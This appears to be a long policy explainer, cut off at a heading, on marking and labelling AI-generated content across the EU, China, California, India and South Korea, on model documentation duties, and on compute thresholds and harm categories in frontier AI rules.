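The simplest way to mark an AI-generated image is with a visible label, such as the words "AI generated" in a corner. Viewers can read it without software, but anyone can crop it out.

Signed metadata is a record stored in the same file as the picture. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. The AI company's software computes a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture. It then adds the hash to a record of which system made the picture and when, and signs that record with the company's private key.

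A program that opens the file recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key, which comes with the file in a certificate. If both checks succeed, the record came from the holder of the private key and nobody has changed the picture since. The program must also check whether the certificate can be trusted, usually by looking up its issuer in an approved list. Signed metadata's main weakness is that it is easily lost. A screenshot copies the picture without the record, and many websites discard metadata when they compress an upload.

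A watermark is part of the content itself. Google DeepMind's SynthID makes tiny changes to an image's pixels, and a matching detector estimates whether those changes are present. The watermark usually survives a screenshot or ordinary compression, though heavier editing can weaken it. Unlike a signature check, detection is statistical and sometimes wrong, and only someone with access to the right detector can do it.

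### How a text watermark works

Text has no pixels, so a text watermark has to be in the choice of words. John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described the best-known method in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model writes one token at a time, and it usually has several reasonable options. The method makes some of them slightly more likely:

1. The software combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a random number.
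2. It uses that number to put some of the model's vocabulary, say a quarter, on a "green list".
3. It raises the probability of the green tokens a little, and the model picks its next token.
4. It repeats the process with a new green list for each token.

Readers don't notice the watermark, because "big" often works as well as "large". A detector with the key can recreate every green list and count the green tokens.

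In text without the watermark, about a quarter of the tokens will be green by chance. For 200 tokens, that is 50, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75) = √37.5, or about 6.1. If the detector counts 90 green tokens, the score is:

z = (90 − 50) / √37.5 ≈ 6.5

A count of 90 is 6.5 standard deviations above the number expected by chance. If the tokens are independent, fewer than one in a billion unmarked texts would have a count that high.

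A detector with a different key creates different green lists. It finds about 50 green tokens, the number expected without a watermark, so it misses even a strong watermark. Two companies can therefore use the same published method and still be unable to recognise each other's text.

Short texts are harder to check. If 45% of the tokens are green, as in the example, a 50-token text scores only about 3.3. Editing also lowers the score. If the watermark survives in only half of the 200-token text after a rewrite, the number of green tokens falls to about 70 and the score is again about 3.3. The method also works poorly when the model has little choice of words, as in a quotation.

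Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, tested SynthID's text watermark, which steers word choice differently. They generated five texts with Google's Gemma 2 model and had another model write a paraphrase and a summary of each. The detector recognised four of the five originals but none of the ten rewritten versions. The test was very small, and the four originals only just passed, scoring 0.520 to 0.527 against a threshold of 0.52. It is weak evidence about longer texts, but it shows that an ordinary rewrite can be enough to hide a weak watermark.

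### The cost of many detectors

A fact-checker who receives the picture of the flooded station does not know which company's system made it, if any did. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, notes that fact-checkers have to upload an image to each AI provider's system in turn. This takes time, and each extra detector adds another chance of a false alarm.

If 20 independent detectors each wrongly flag 1% of unmarked pictures, the chance that at least one flags a given unmarked picture is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. A newsroom that checked 1,000 genuine photographs with all 20 would wrongly suspect about 180 of them.

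The companies could bring the combined false-alarm rate back down to 1% by making each detector strict enough to wrongly flag only about 0.05% of unmarked content. For the green-list method, that means raising the required score from about 2.33 to 3.29. The half-rewritten text scores 3.27, so it would pass the lower threshold but just miss the higher one. With more detectors, fact-checkers must accept either more false alarms or more missed watermarks.

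The 18% figure would be lower if the detectors tended to make mistakes on the same pictures, or if each were more accurate. Nemecek and colleagues propose a scorecard in which the top score requires a false alarm rate below 0.1%. At 0.1%, 20 detectors would raise at least one false alarm about 2% of the time.

With C2PA metadata, one program can check every company's signature. A single metadata format is therefore valuable, and companies give up little by adopting it.

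### The rules in December 2026

Five jurisdictions have detailed rules in force.

| Jurisdiction | Mark for software | Label for people | In force since |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Machine-readable marking; the EU's code generally requires signed metadata and a watermark | Deepfakes and some text on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |
| China | A set metadata field; watermark optional | Words of a minimum size, or a sound | 1 September 2025 |
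| California | Hidden disclosure in images, video and audio | Provider must offer users the option | 2 August 2026 |
| India | Permanent metadata or a similar mark, where feasible | Prominent label on realistic synthetic images, video and audio | 20 February 2026 |
| South Korea | Can replace a visible label on most output, if the provider also notifies the user | Clear label on deepfakes | 22 January 2026 |

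The EU's rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out one way to comply. The code is voluntary and separate from the one for general-purpose models. Signatories must put both signed metadata and a watermark on images, audio, video and formatted documents. Plain text needs only a watermark, because it cannot carry metadata, and text shorter than 200 tokens is exempt. Signatories must also provide a detector, which is generally free to use.

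IPTC concludes that only C2PA meets the marking code's terms for signed metadata, though the code does not name it. On 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the marking section, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Faegre Drinker (2026) reports the same maximum fine for breaking the law's marking requirement as for breaking its rules on general-purpose models.

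China regulates the marks in more detail. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* translates a standard that companies must follow. A label on an image must include "AI" or its Chinese equivalent and a word for "generated" or "synthesised". The text's height must be at least 5% of the image's shorter side, or 54 pixels on a 1,920 × 1,080 picture. A video must show a label at the start for at least two seconds. The "AIGC" field in the metadata records who made the content and whether it is, may be or appears to be AI-generated.

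Chinese law encourages watermarks but does not require them. Yu Yonghe, an official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, explained in February 2026 that many small and medium-sized websites lacked the technical capacity for them. Yu reports that the main AI services labelled more than 150 billion items in about four months, according to Geopolitechs' translation of his article, *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. This shows that the system can work on a huge scale, but not how much AI-generated content still circulates unlabelled. Enforcement has since become stricter, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026).

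California's AI Transparency Act, which does not cover text, applies to providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. Providers must include a hidden disclosure in generated content that gives their name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also offer a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment moved the start date from January to August 2026. It also requires large online platforms, from January 2027, to show users the provenance data they find in content, and makers of new cameras, from 2028, to offer a way to record such data.

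India added its marking rules to its regulations for online platforms and other intermediaries. A draft would have required visible labels to cover at least 10% of an image, but the government dropped that figure from the final version. Large social media companies must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and take technical steps to check the answer. South Korea's marking duty is part of its AI Basic Act, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

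### One picture for five jurisdictions

A company could put all of these marks on the picture of the flooded station:

1. It adds a visible label in the corner, with "AI" and the words for "generated" in Chinese and any other language it needs.
2. It adds a hidden watermark.
3. It fills in China's AIGC field.
4. It creates a C2PA record with the details that California requires and signs it.

The Chinese field does not interfere with the C2PA record. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* reports that Chinese guidance gives the field its own labelled place within a common metadata format. China's standard allows only one copy of its record in each file, but the most natural reading is that this limit applies only to the AIGC record, so the file can also carry a C2PA record. The rules for pictures mostly add to one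 another, so a company can meet them all with some extra work.

The company has to sign last because if the file changes later, it will no longer match the hash. If someone posts the picture on a Chinese platform, China's labelling measures, as translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), require the platform to add its name and a reference number to the metadata. That edit would normally make the C2PA check fail, even though the picture itself is unchanged. The platform could avoid this by adding a new signed C2PA record that describes the edit, or the AI company could leave the Chinese field out of the hash when it signs the file. Neither solution requires a change in the law, but platforms and developers would have to agree on one.

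The rules are harder to combine when a user wants a picture without a visible label. In China, a provider may supply such a picture if it explains the user's labelling duties and keeps logs for at least six months. India forbids intermediaries from letting users remove required labels. A company can follow the Indian rule everywhere, but then it couldn't supply a Chinese film studio with pictures without visible labels, which Chinese law allows.

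Plain text is another difficult case. A chatbot can put a watermark in its answer for the EU and the letters "AI" at the top for China. If someone copies the answer into an email and deletes those letters, only the watermark is left, and China does not require one. No format can solve this because plain text has nowhere to store a record.

Some duties are separate from marking the file, so even perfect marking does not fulfil them. California, for example, requires a free detector, and India expects large social media companies to carry out checks.

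### Arguments over a common watermark

Nemecek and colleagues argue that watermarking without common standards is mostly symbolic. Laws use words like "robust" without defining a measurable level. California, for example, requires a disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. A company can therefore add a weak watermark and say that it complies. It may also have commercial reasons not to do better, since strong watermarks cost money and customers may prefer a competitor whose output has none.

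One proposal includes three remedies. A public library of tests would measure how well each watermark survives changes such as image compression or paraphrasing. Independent auditors would send content to a company's detector and check its answers without seeing how the detector works. Regulators would penalise companies that fail or refuse an audit. NIST would certify the results, while a faster-moving consortium would maintain the tests.

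This would standardise the tests and leave companies free to choose their own watermarks. A more ambitious approach would make every company use the same watermark and key. A fact-checker would then need one detector instead of 20, and the chance of a false alarm in the example would fall from 18% to 1%.

The main objection to a single watermark is that a method that defeats it would work on every company's content. Sharing a key is also dangerous because, with a method like the green list, anyone who can detect the watermark can also forge it. If 50 companies held the key and one of them leaked it, someone could add the watermark to a genuine photograph of a flood so that people would dismiss it as fake. With separate keys, the same leak would undermine only one company's watermark. C2PA does not have this weakness, since anyone can check a signature with the public key but only the holder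 of the private key can create one.

Text watermarks are still unreliable for short passages, and a law that required today's best method might also prevent companies from adopting a better one. The EU's marking code avoids this by allowing other techniques, or even a single one, if the company can show that they perform at least as well as the current combination. A company that replaces its detector must ensure that the new one still recognises older marks. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

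Having many different watermarks adds less protection than one might expect, because variety does not make weak watermarks stronger, and someone who wants an unmarked fake needs only one system that adds none. People who run an open model on their own computers can often turn the watermark off. A single compulsory watermark would not stop them either, so these limits do little to strengthen the case for one.

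Common tests would have most of the benefits of a common watermark with fewer of the risks. Signatories to the EU's marking code may use their own internal benchmarks until recognised ones appear. If one company reports that its watermark survives 95% of edits and another reports 80%, the second may have tested against harder edits. A shared test would make those figures comparable without requiring either company to change its watermark. Companies may design their watermarks to pass a known test, as they can with model evaluations, so the tests would need regular updates.

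### A shared way to find detectors

Fact-checkers do not need every company to use the same watermark if they can find out which detector to ask. The EU's marking code requires signatories to make this easier by 2 February 2027. They can choose from three main options, or use another that works about as well:

- a common access method, which lets one program send the same query to many companies' detectors;
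- a signpost, a publicly readable mark in the content that identifies the right detector;
- a joint detector, which a group of companies runs together and any other signatory can join.

A common access method saves time, but if the program has to query all 20 detectors, the chance of a false alarm is still 18%. A signpost greatly reduces that risk. The program runs only the detector that the signpost identifies, and it runs none on most genuine photographs because they have no signpost. This assumes that programs rarely detect a signpost where there is none. A joint detector can also keep false alarms down if its operators set the threshold for the whole group of watermarks rather than for each one separately.

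A public signpost is easier to remove or fake than a secret watermark, but a fake one does little harm because it leads to a detector that finds nothing. If someone removes a real signpost, the fact-checker can still try all the detectors, though this raises the risk of a false alarm for that one picture.

Signposts are also better for privacy. A journalist with an unpublished video may not want to send it to 20 companies, particularly if the video is about one of them. The marking code requires detection services to delete uploads immediately after the check, but it is safer not to send the video to 19 irrelevant companies.

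Signatories may choose different options, so fact-checkers could still need several tools. A public directory that lists each detector's address, the types of content it covers and how to query it would help. Others should be free to copy the directory, so that it does not depend on one organisation as the CVE programme did. It could also include the free detectors that California requires, even though California and the EU have different marking rules.

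China's metadata needs no such directory, since any program that knows the format can read it. Yu writes that China will work on getting platforms to recognize each other's hidden labels. Converting between the Chinese and C2PA formats is possible but imperfect in both directions. According to IPTC, Meta, Apple and Google use its standard metadata property for the source of an image, Digital Source Type, and C2PA is adopting it. A converter could translate the property's value for AI-generated images into a "1" in China's AIGC field, the code for content that is definitely AI-generated. But the AIGC field has no separate code for a real photograph edited with AI. When converting from the Chinese format to C2PA, a converter cannot supply the AI company's signature if the company never made one. It can only sign a statement that it found a Chinese label in the file.

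### Why visible labels can differ

The wording of labels on AI-generated content can vary by country. Someone in São Paulo gains nothing if viewers in Seoul see the same label, and each will better understand a label in their own language. Researchers do not need uniform wording either, because they can use the metadata to count AI-generated pictures.

Letting labels vary by country can also make them more effective. Before the EU chose its icons, researchers tested different designs with people in several member states. People noticed all of the designs, but those with a word such as "modified" were clearer. The EU therefore has one icon for AI-generated content and another for content modified with AI. These results may not apply in other countries, where people read different scripts and use different apps.

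One month after China's labelling rules took effect, a survey by the national cybersecurity standards committee found that 76% of internet users had noticed more labels and 60% thought the labels helped them recognise AI-generated content. The survey asked for people's opinions, so it does not show whether they had become better at spotting fakes. If countries test different label designs in the same way, they can learn which ones work.

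The case for a common standard is stronger when people have to learn what a signal means. In China, audio can carry the rhythm short-long-short-short, Morse code for "AI", instead of a spoken label. Listeners in other countries would probably hear only beeps. The EU also lets companies use a sound instead of words, as long as they explain it to the public, while a task force develops a common one. It would help if countries agreed on one sound before millions of people learn several, but a spoken label such as "this voice is AI-generated" needs no such agreement.

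Differences in which content needs a label are more serious than differences in the label's wording. Giardini and colleagues warn that people may get used to labels on some kinds of content and then trust everything else. A Californian might assume that an unlabelled picture is real, although the state's law only requires providers to offer a label as an option. Uniform rules would reduce this confusion but not end it, because people who make fakes to deceive will not label them. Teaching the public that unlabelled content is genuine is therefore risky under any rules.

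A platform can also adapt a label to its audience if the metadata survives. Suppose a Korean company generates a video with AI and labels it in Korean, and someone posts it in Portugal. The platform can read the C2PA metadata and show the EU's icon with an explanation in Portuguese. If the platform discards the metadata when it compresses the video, Portuguese viewers will see only the Korean label.

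## Model documentation

Governments require separate documents on how a developer built or tested a model, which a label identifying a picture as AI-made doesn't explain. A developer with a frontier model may now have to write two of these documents for the EU and one under the state laws. The OECD also runs a voluntary questionnaire on similar subjects.

### The four documents

The table below draws on the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, METR's summary of the EU and state rules, and CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

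| Document | Readers | Subject | Timing | Public part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Model Documentation Form | AI Office, national authorities, companies that build on the model | How the developer built the model and what it is for | Complete when the model enters the EU market; authorities see it on request | None |
| EU safety and security model report | AI Office | Why the model's risks are acceptable | Before the model enters the EU market | A summary, if the public needs one to assess or reduce the risks |
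| State transparency report | Anyone | Basic facts and a summary of catastrophic risk assessments | By the day of release | All of it, apart from redactions |
| Hiroshima report | Anyone | How the company manages AI risks in general | Yearly updates, which are optional | All of it |

The two EU documents come from different chapters of the Code of Practice. According to the European Commission, any provider of a general-purpose model can use the form to show compliance, while the safety report is only for the most advanced models. In the safety report, the developer describes the model's design and abilities, explains how it looked for risks and reduced them, and justifies accepting those that remain.

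California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can put this information in a system card, the report on a model's abilities, risks and tests that companies often publish at release.

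The Hiroshima framework is named after a process that the G7 began in 2023 under Japan's presidency. Companies answer questions on seven areas, including risk identification, information security and content authentication, and the OECD publishes the answers. The first reports were due in April 2025. Each report covers a company rather than a particular model, so a company that releases four models in a year might write one Hiroshima report and four state reports. Salesforce argues in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* that the framework reduces fragmentation. The framework may help companies organise their answers, but filing a Hiroshima report does not fulfil any duty under the EU or state laws.

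The EU safety report and the state report overlap most. Both cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The EU adds harmful manipulation, and the states add serious crimes such as extortion. A developer could write one assessment of all these risks and use the relevant parts in each report. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) takes this approach for the frameworks underlying such reports. It is a single document for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the EU's code and partly on SB 53.

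### One form for three readers

The EU's form is useful when readers need different amounts of detail. The developer records each fact once, and the form specifies who may receive it and at what level of precision.

Llama 3.1 405B, the Meta model from the first joint testing exercise, makes a convenient example because Meta published its main figures. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, per parameter for each token:

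6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

On the form, those figures would look like this:

| Fact | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4.05 × 10^11 | 100 to 500 billion | 100 to 500 billion |
| Training computation | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | About 10^25 FLOP | Nothing |
| Amount of training data | 1.6 × 10^13 tokens | 2 × 10^13 tokens | Nothing |
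| Hardware needed to run the model | Nothing | Nothing | A description |

A developer that keeps the most precise figure, such as 3.8 × 10^25, can round it for everyone else, but an authority that receives only "about 10^25" cannot recover the original. Authorities must give a legal basis and a purpose when they request information, and may request only what they strictly need. Other jurisdictions could use the same fields with different levels of precision, and the developer would not have to measure anything twice.

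### What a system card would supply

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 is more than 100 pages long. It predates SB 53 and the final EU form, so Anthropic did not write it to satisfy either, but it is still a fair test of how much of the four documents' content a detailed public report can supply.

| Document | What the card would supply | What would be missing |
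|---|---|---|
| EU form | Model names, kinds of training data, an outline of data cleaning, usage policy | Parameters, training computation, amount of data, energy used for training |
| EU safety report | Risk tests, safeguards, outside testing | The model's architecture and a justification for each of the EU's risk categories |
| State report | Most of the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside testers | An account of steps taken under the framework that SB 53 now requires |
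| Hiroshima report | Much of the material on identifying and testing for risks | Company-wide matters, such as content authentication |

The card comes closest to completing the state report. The gaps in the EU form are mostly numbers that a developer has or can estimate but keeps private. A common template would not produce those numbers unless a law also required developers to disclose them.

The form would give the numbers to the AI Office but not to the public, and the state reports do not require them. *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler, 2026) argues that companies should have to publish how much computing power they use, since they already track it and researchers need the figures to understand what drives AI progress.

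### How far disclosures differ

Documentation rules were much vaguer in 2024. That year, Howell and Ifayemi compared eight policy frameworks in *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, written for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups. They found few serious conflicts, mainly because the frameworks gave so little detail about what a document should contain. They expected inconsistencies to appear as the EU and the G7 added detail, and recommended that governments agree on standard documents, with training datasets as a priority.

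The EU and the states have since set detailed requirements, and these differ. The EU's form has a group of fields on training data, while the state transparency reports have none. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data.

Howell and Ifayemi also warned against agreeing on the lowest common denominator. The EU's form and the basic part of California's report share only a few items, mainly the release date, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A uniform document limited to those items would be easy to agree on, but it would omit the EU's information on training and California's on catastrophic risk.

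Companies' voluntary disclosures differ even more than the rules. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they make public. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, received no points for basic information about their flagship models, such as size and architecture (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

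The average was 17 points lower than in 2024, but the two years are hard to compare because the researchers had made several indicators stricter and added new companies. Far fewer companies also agreed to submit their own reports, so the researchers gathered the information themselves for six of the 13. Still, some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta, which had been open about Llama 3.1, released no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

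IBM and xAI are both American companies, so different national laws cannot explain most of the 81-point gap between them. Wan and colleagues attribute the variation mainly to how much priority each company gives transparency. Companies that sell mostly to other businesses scored much higher than those that sell to consumers, perhaps because business customers insist on documentation before they buy.

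One company can also document its models unevenly. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, graded the documentation of 39 models on 21 questions drawn from the AI Act. Scores ranged from 18 to 38 out of 42. OpenAI's two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, each scored 31, although OpenAI had received no points in the index for basic information about its flagship. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model whose developers had the AI Act in mind from the start, scored highest. This is only one model, but its score suggests that developers can document a model in detail when they plan for it.

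### A nutrition label for AI

*Position* proposes a machine-readable "nutrition label" to address its concern that developers have to repeat assessments for different jurisdictions. The label is a file with standard fields for a system's identity, intended use, training data, test results, fairness, energy use and monitoring. The developer signs it cryptographically, and a separate section links the fields to each jurisdiction's rules. Companies could "comply once and reuse everywhere", while governments would keep their own legal limits.

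The proposal includes a worked example of a label for a system that helps recruiters sort résumés. Only some of its figures convert directly to the units on the EU's form. The label's 42,000 kilowatt-hours for training convert exactly to 42 megawatt-hours, the unit on the form. But for running the model, the label gives energy per 1,000 tokens, while the form requires the number of arithmetic operations. Chips differ in how much energy they use per operation, so the developer would need another measurement or an estimate.

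The example also has no fields for training computation, parameters or catastrophic risk, which is understandable for a recruitment tool. The proposal allows extra blocks of fields, but with enough of them the label would become a bundle of national forms in one file. The proposal's detailed crosswalk covers only the EU's AI Act and NIST's framework, so the claim that the label can be reused everywhere is still largely untested.

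Fairness is a harder case, because jurisdictions may want different measures. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 25 of the women are qualified. The system selects 80% of the qualified applicants of each sex and nobody else, so it selects 40 men and 20 women. The system is perfectly fair as measured by equal opportunity, which compares the selection rates of qualified applicants. But women's overall selection rate is half of men's, far below the 0.8 minimum that the worked example uses for age groups. A regulator who needs the ratio of overall selection rates cannot calculate it from the equal opportunity result.

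*Position* deals with this by requiring developers to name the measure they used and explain why they chose it. That prevents a misunderstanding, but a regulator that uses a different measure still lacks the result it needs. Recording the counts (how many people in each group applied, were qualified and were selected) would be more useful, because each regulator could then calculate its own measure. Regulators would still need to agree on who counts as qualified.

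Some of the information on the label also has to stay confidential. If a developer signs the whole file and then deletes the exact number of parameters before sending it to a customer, the signature no longer matches. The developer could instead sign a separate version for each reader, or sign each field individually, but then readers would not all receive the same label.

*Position* acknowledges that a valid signature does not prove the figures were right, so outside auditors would have to check them. It expects government buyers to begin requiring labels within a year or two and formal standards bodies to approve them within four or five years, without waiting for a treaty. A small set of shared fields could plausibly spread that way, but replacing every jurisdiction's own document would be much harder.

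### Two sets of accounting rules

Investors have managed with two major accounting rulebooks for decades. American companies use US Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (US GAAP). Companies in many other countries use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which the EU has required for listed companies' group accounts since 2005.

The same business can report different profits under US GAAP and IFRS. Suppose a manufacturer earns $150 million before counting the $100 million it spent this year developing a new engine. Under US GAAP, it would normally deduct the full cost at once and report a profit of $50 million. Under IFRS, if the project meets certain conditions, the manufacturer treats the cost as an asset and spreads it over the engine's life. If it deducts $10 million a year for ten years, starting this year, it reports a profit of $140 million this year.

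For years, foreign companies with shares listed in the United States had to publish a reconciliation showing how their profit and equity would change under US accounting rules (US GAAP). When Daimler-Benz listed in New York in 1993, its profit of 615 million Deutschmarks under German rules became a loss of more than 1.8 billion under US GAAP.

In November 2007, the US Securities and Exchange Commission stopped requiring foreign companies to reconcile their accounts to US GAAP if they used IFRS exactly as the international board had issued it. Companies that used a national variation generally still had to reconcile their accounts, and American companies still had to use US GAAP.

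In *Does Eliminating the Form 20-F Reconciliation from IFRS to U.S. GAAP Have Capital Market Consequences?* (2012), Yongtae Kim, Haidan Li and Siqi Li studied foreign companies using IFRS before and after the change. If the reconciliation had contained information that investors could not get elsewhere, removing it should have made the shares harder to trade, because buyers would worry that sellers knew more than they did. Kim and colleagues found no evidence of this, and no significant changes in the companies' cost of raising equity, the accuracy of analysts' forecasts or the share of stock that institutions held.

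The financial crisis began around the same time, so a small effect would have been hard to detect. Earlier research also found more trading when reconciliations revealed larger differences, which suggests some investors used them. Even so, the feared damage did not appear, and companies saved the cost of preparing a second set of figures.

AI regulators cannot yet rely on the conditions that made this possible. The American and international accounting boards had been working to bring their rules closer together since 2002. Independent auditors check the accounts, and an analyst can find revenue, assets and debts under either set of rules. But if a state AI transparency report gives no figure for training computation, a European reader has nothing to reconcile. The accounting case supports accepting different documents only once they contain comparable facts.

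### Comparable facts for different readers

People disagree about whether model documentation should prioritize comparable fields or suit particular readers. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) note that investors, governments, civil society groups and researchers make different decisions, so no single report can serve them all. But they also want standard topics and formats, as in financial reporting, so that readers can compare companies and follow changes over time.

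*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 400 people, is the best evidence for separate documents. Only 28% of ordinary users thought that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of people who build AI products and 49% of policymakers. The paper concludes that a single standard would not serve everyone. The gap between users and builders is more reliable than the exact figure for policymakers, because the survey included 250 users but only 56 policymakers, many of whom the researchers reached through their own contacts.

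However, that is a reason to vary documents by reader, and only a weak reason to vary them by country. A nurse in Lyon and a nurse in Chicago probably both want to know whether they can trust a chatbot's answer about a drug, while an official in either city may need the results of weapons tests. All three groups in the survey also had similar goals for transparency, mainly accuracy and privacy. A developer could keep one set of facts and write several documents from it, much as a drug company combines common modules with a regional one.

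*New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reports that a participant in a Brookings discussion made a similar distinction, saying that technical systems and the meanings of terms should be interoperable, while laws need only be compatible. For model documentation, this means authorities should first agree how to define a few facts that many documents use.

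A common field name is not enough if laws define the field differently, as they do for training computation. The AI Act's explanatory text includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data, along with the main training run and fine-tuning. SB 53 includes the original training run and later modifications, but does not mention synthetic data. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for the main run, 1 × 10^25 for fine-tuning and 2 × 10^25 for generating synthetic data could therefore correctly report a total of 1.1 × 10^26 in Europe and 9 × 10^25 in California.

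If the developer records the three amounts separately, each authority can add up the ones its law includes, so the two jurisdictions do not need to agree on one total. The EU's form already requires developers to explain how they measured training computation, but a free-text explanation is harder to compare than three numbers.

The model version would also benefit from a common definition, because developers can change a model after release without renaming it. If a developer weakens a model's safeguards in May, for example, an April test report and a June incident report may use the same name for two quite different systems. *Silent Updates* (2026) proposes disclosure duties for such changes and scores providers on what they disclose publicly after deployment. A low score is evidence of missing public information, not of misconduct.

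The EU's form has a field for proving which model a document describes. For a model that people can download, the developer can give a hash of the files, which would reveal any change. For a model that runs only on the developer's servers, the form accepts the web address of the service, which can stay the same after an update. A dated version number would fix this if the developer issued a new one whenever it changed the weights or the safeguards. An official with a Californian incident report could then check whether a European safety report described the same version, even though the two documents had different contents and readers.

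## Thresholds, audits and the strictness of the rules

A developer has to write safety reports and notify authorities of incidents only if a law covers its models. The EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than the American state laws do. Illinois requires a yearly audit, but California and New York do not.

### Who has to comply

The AI Act's basic duties on documentation and copyright start at about 10^23 FLOP of training computation, and its safety duties start at 10^25. As METR explains, the AI Office can exempt a model above the higher threshold from the safety duties or extend them to a model below it. The state laws start at 10^26 FLOP. Most of their duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

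Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter for each token, the training takes:

6 × 200 billion × 20 trillion = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This is more than twice the EU's threshold but less than a quarter of the states'. In the table, it is model A.

| Model | Training computation | Developer's revenue | EU safety duties | State duties |
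|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 200 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | $2 billion | Yes | None |
| B: 500 billion parameters, 40 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | $300 million | Yes | Incident reports and basic facts about the model |
| C: same as B | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | $2 billion | Yes | All |

Models B and C are equally dangerous, but only C's developer has to publish a framework and summarise its risk assessments. The revenue test exempts companies that might struggle to pay for compliance, but it could also exempt a start-up that has raised billions from investors and trained a very large model before earning much.

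The way a law counts computation can matter as much as its threshold. The developer in the earlier example, whose total was 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP under Europe's rules and 9 × 10^25 under California's, would fall just below California's threshold. If California also counted synthetic data, its law would cover the developer at the same threshold.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked about fifteen models between the 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds. Only three were above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The true number was probably higher, since companies often keep their training computation private and METR lists Google and Anthropic, which have no models among the three, as developers that the state laws govern.

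Computation is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is a rough guide to what a model can do. If better methods let a company match model C's capabilities with a third of the computation, the new model would need 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the state laws would not cover it.

Lawmakers have tried to address the risk from smaller models. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act also covered distilled models, which developers train on the output of larger ones. CSIS links the clause to the January 2025 release of R1, a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Legislators later dropped the clause, and CSIS notes that other techniques could produce small, dangerous models too. A draft of SB 53 told California's attorney general to alert the legislature if smaller developers became a serious risk, but covering them would still have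 required a new law. The AI Office can act much faster, but a company that trains its models with less than 10^25 FLOP therefore cannot be certain that the safety duties will never apply to it.

Different thresholds cause developers little trouble, since each company can work out which laws apply, but they matter more to the public. If model A could help someone make a biological weapon, people in Chicago would be in as much danger as people in Paris. But only the EU would have required a risk assessment, and the developer would have to publish at most a summary of it.

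### Which harms count

The state laws count a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and only if it comes from a listed cause. The EU's Code of Practice also covers harmful manipulation. It sets no minimum number of deaths and instead requires that the impact be "significant".

Suppose a model could run a campaign of personal messages that tricked 200,000 people into staying home on election day. An EU signatory has to consider that risk, but the state laws do not mention manipulation. Or suppose a model could carry out a cyberattack that did $400 million of damage and injured nobody. The state laws cover cyberattacks, but this one would do too little damage to qualify. The EU could still treat the impact as significant.

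CSIS reports that earlier American bills set the casualty threshold at 100 deaths, and that SB 53 halved it before the other states followed. The change probably makes little difference to a risk assessment. Nobody can predict whether a future biological attack would kill 40 people or 120, so a developer would run much the same tests for either threshold. Adding a new category of harm, such as manipulation, does change the assessment, because the developer needs different tests and specialists.

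Differences in the categories may also reflect local values. European governments have been more willing than American ones to regulate political persuasion, and the US Constitution protects much of it as free speech. That is a reason to let the EU keep manipulation on its list without requiring the states to add it. Local values seem much less likely to justify leaving biological weapons off a list.

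### Illinois's yearly audit

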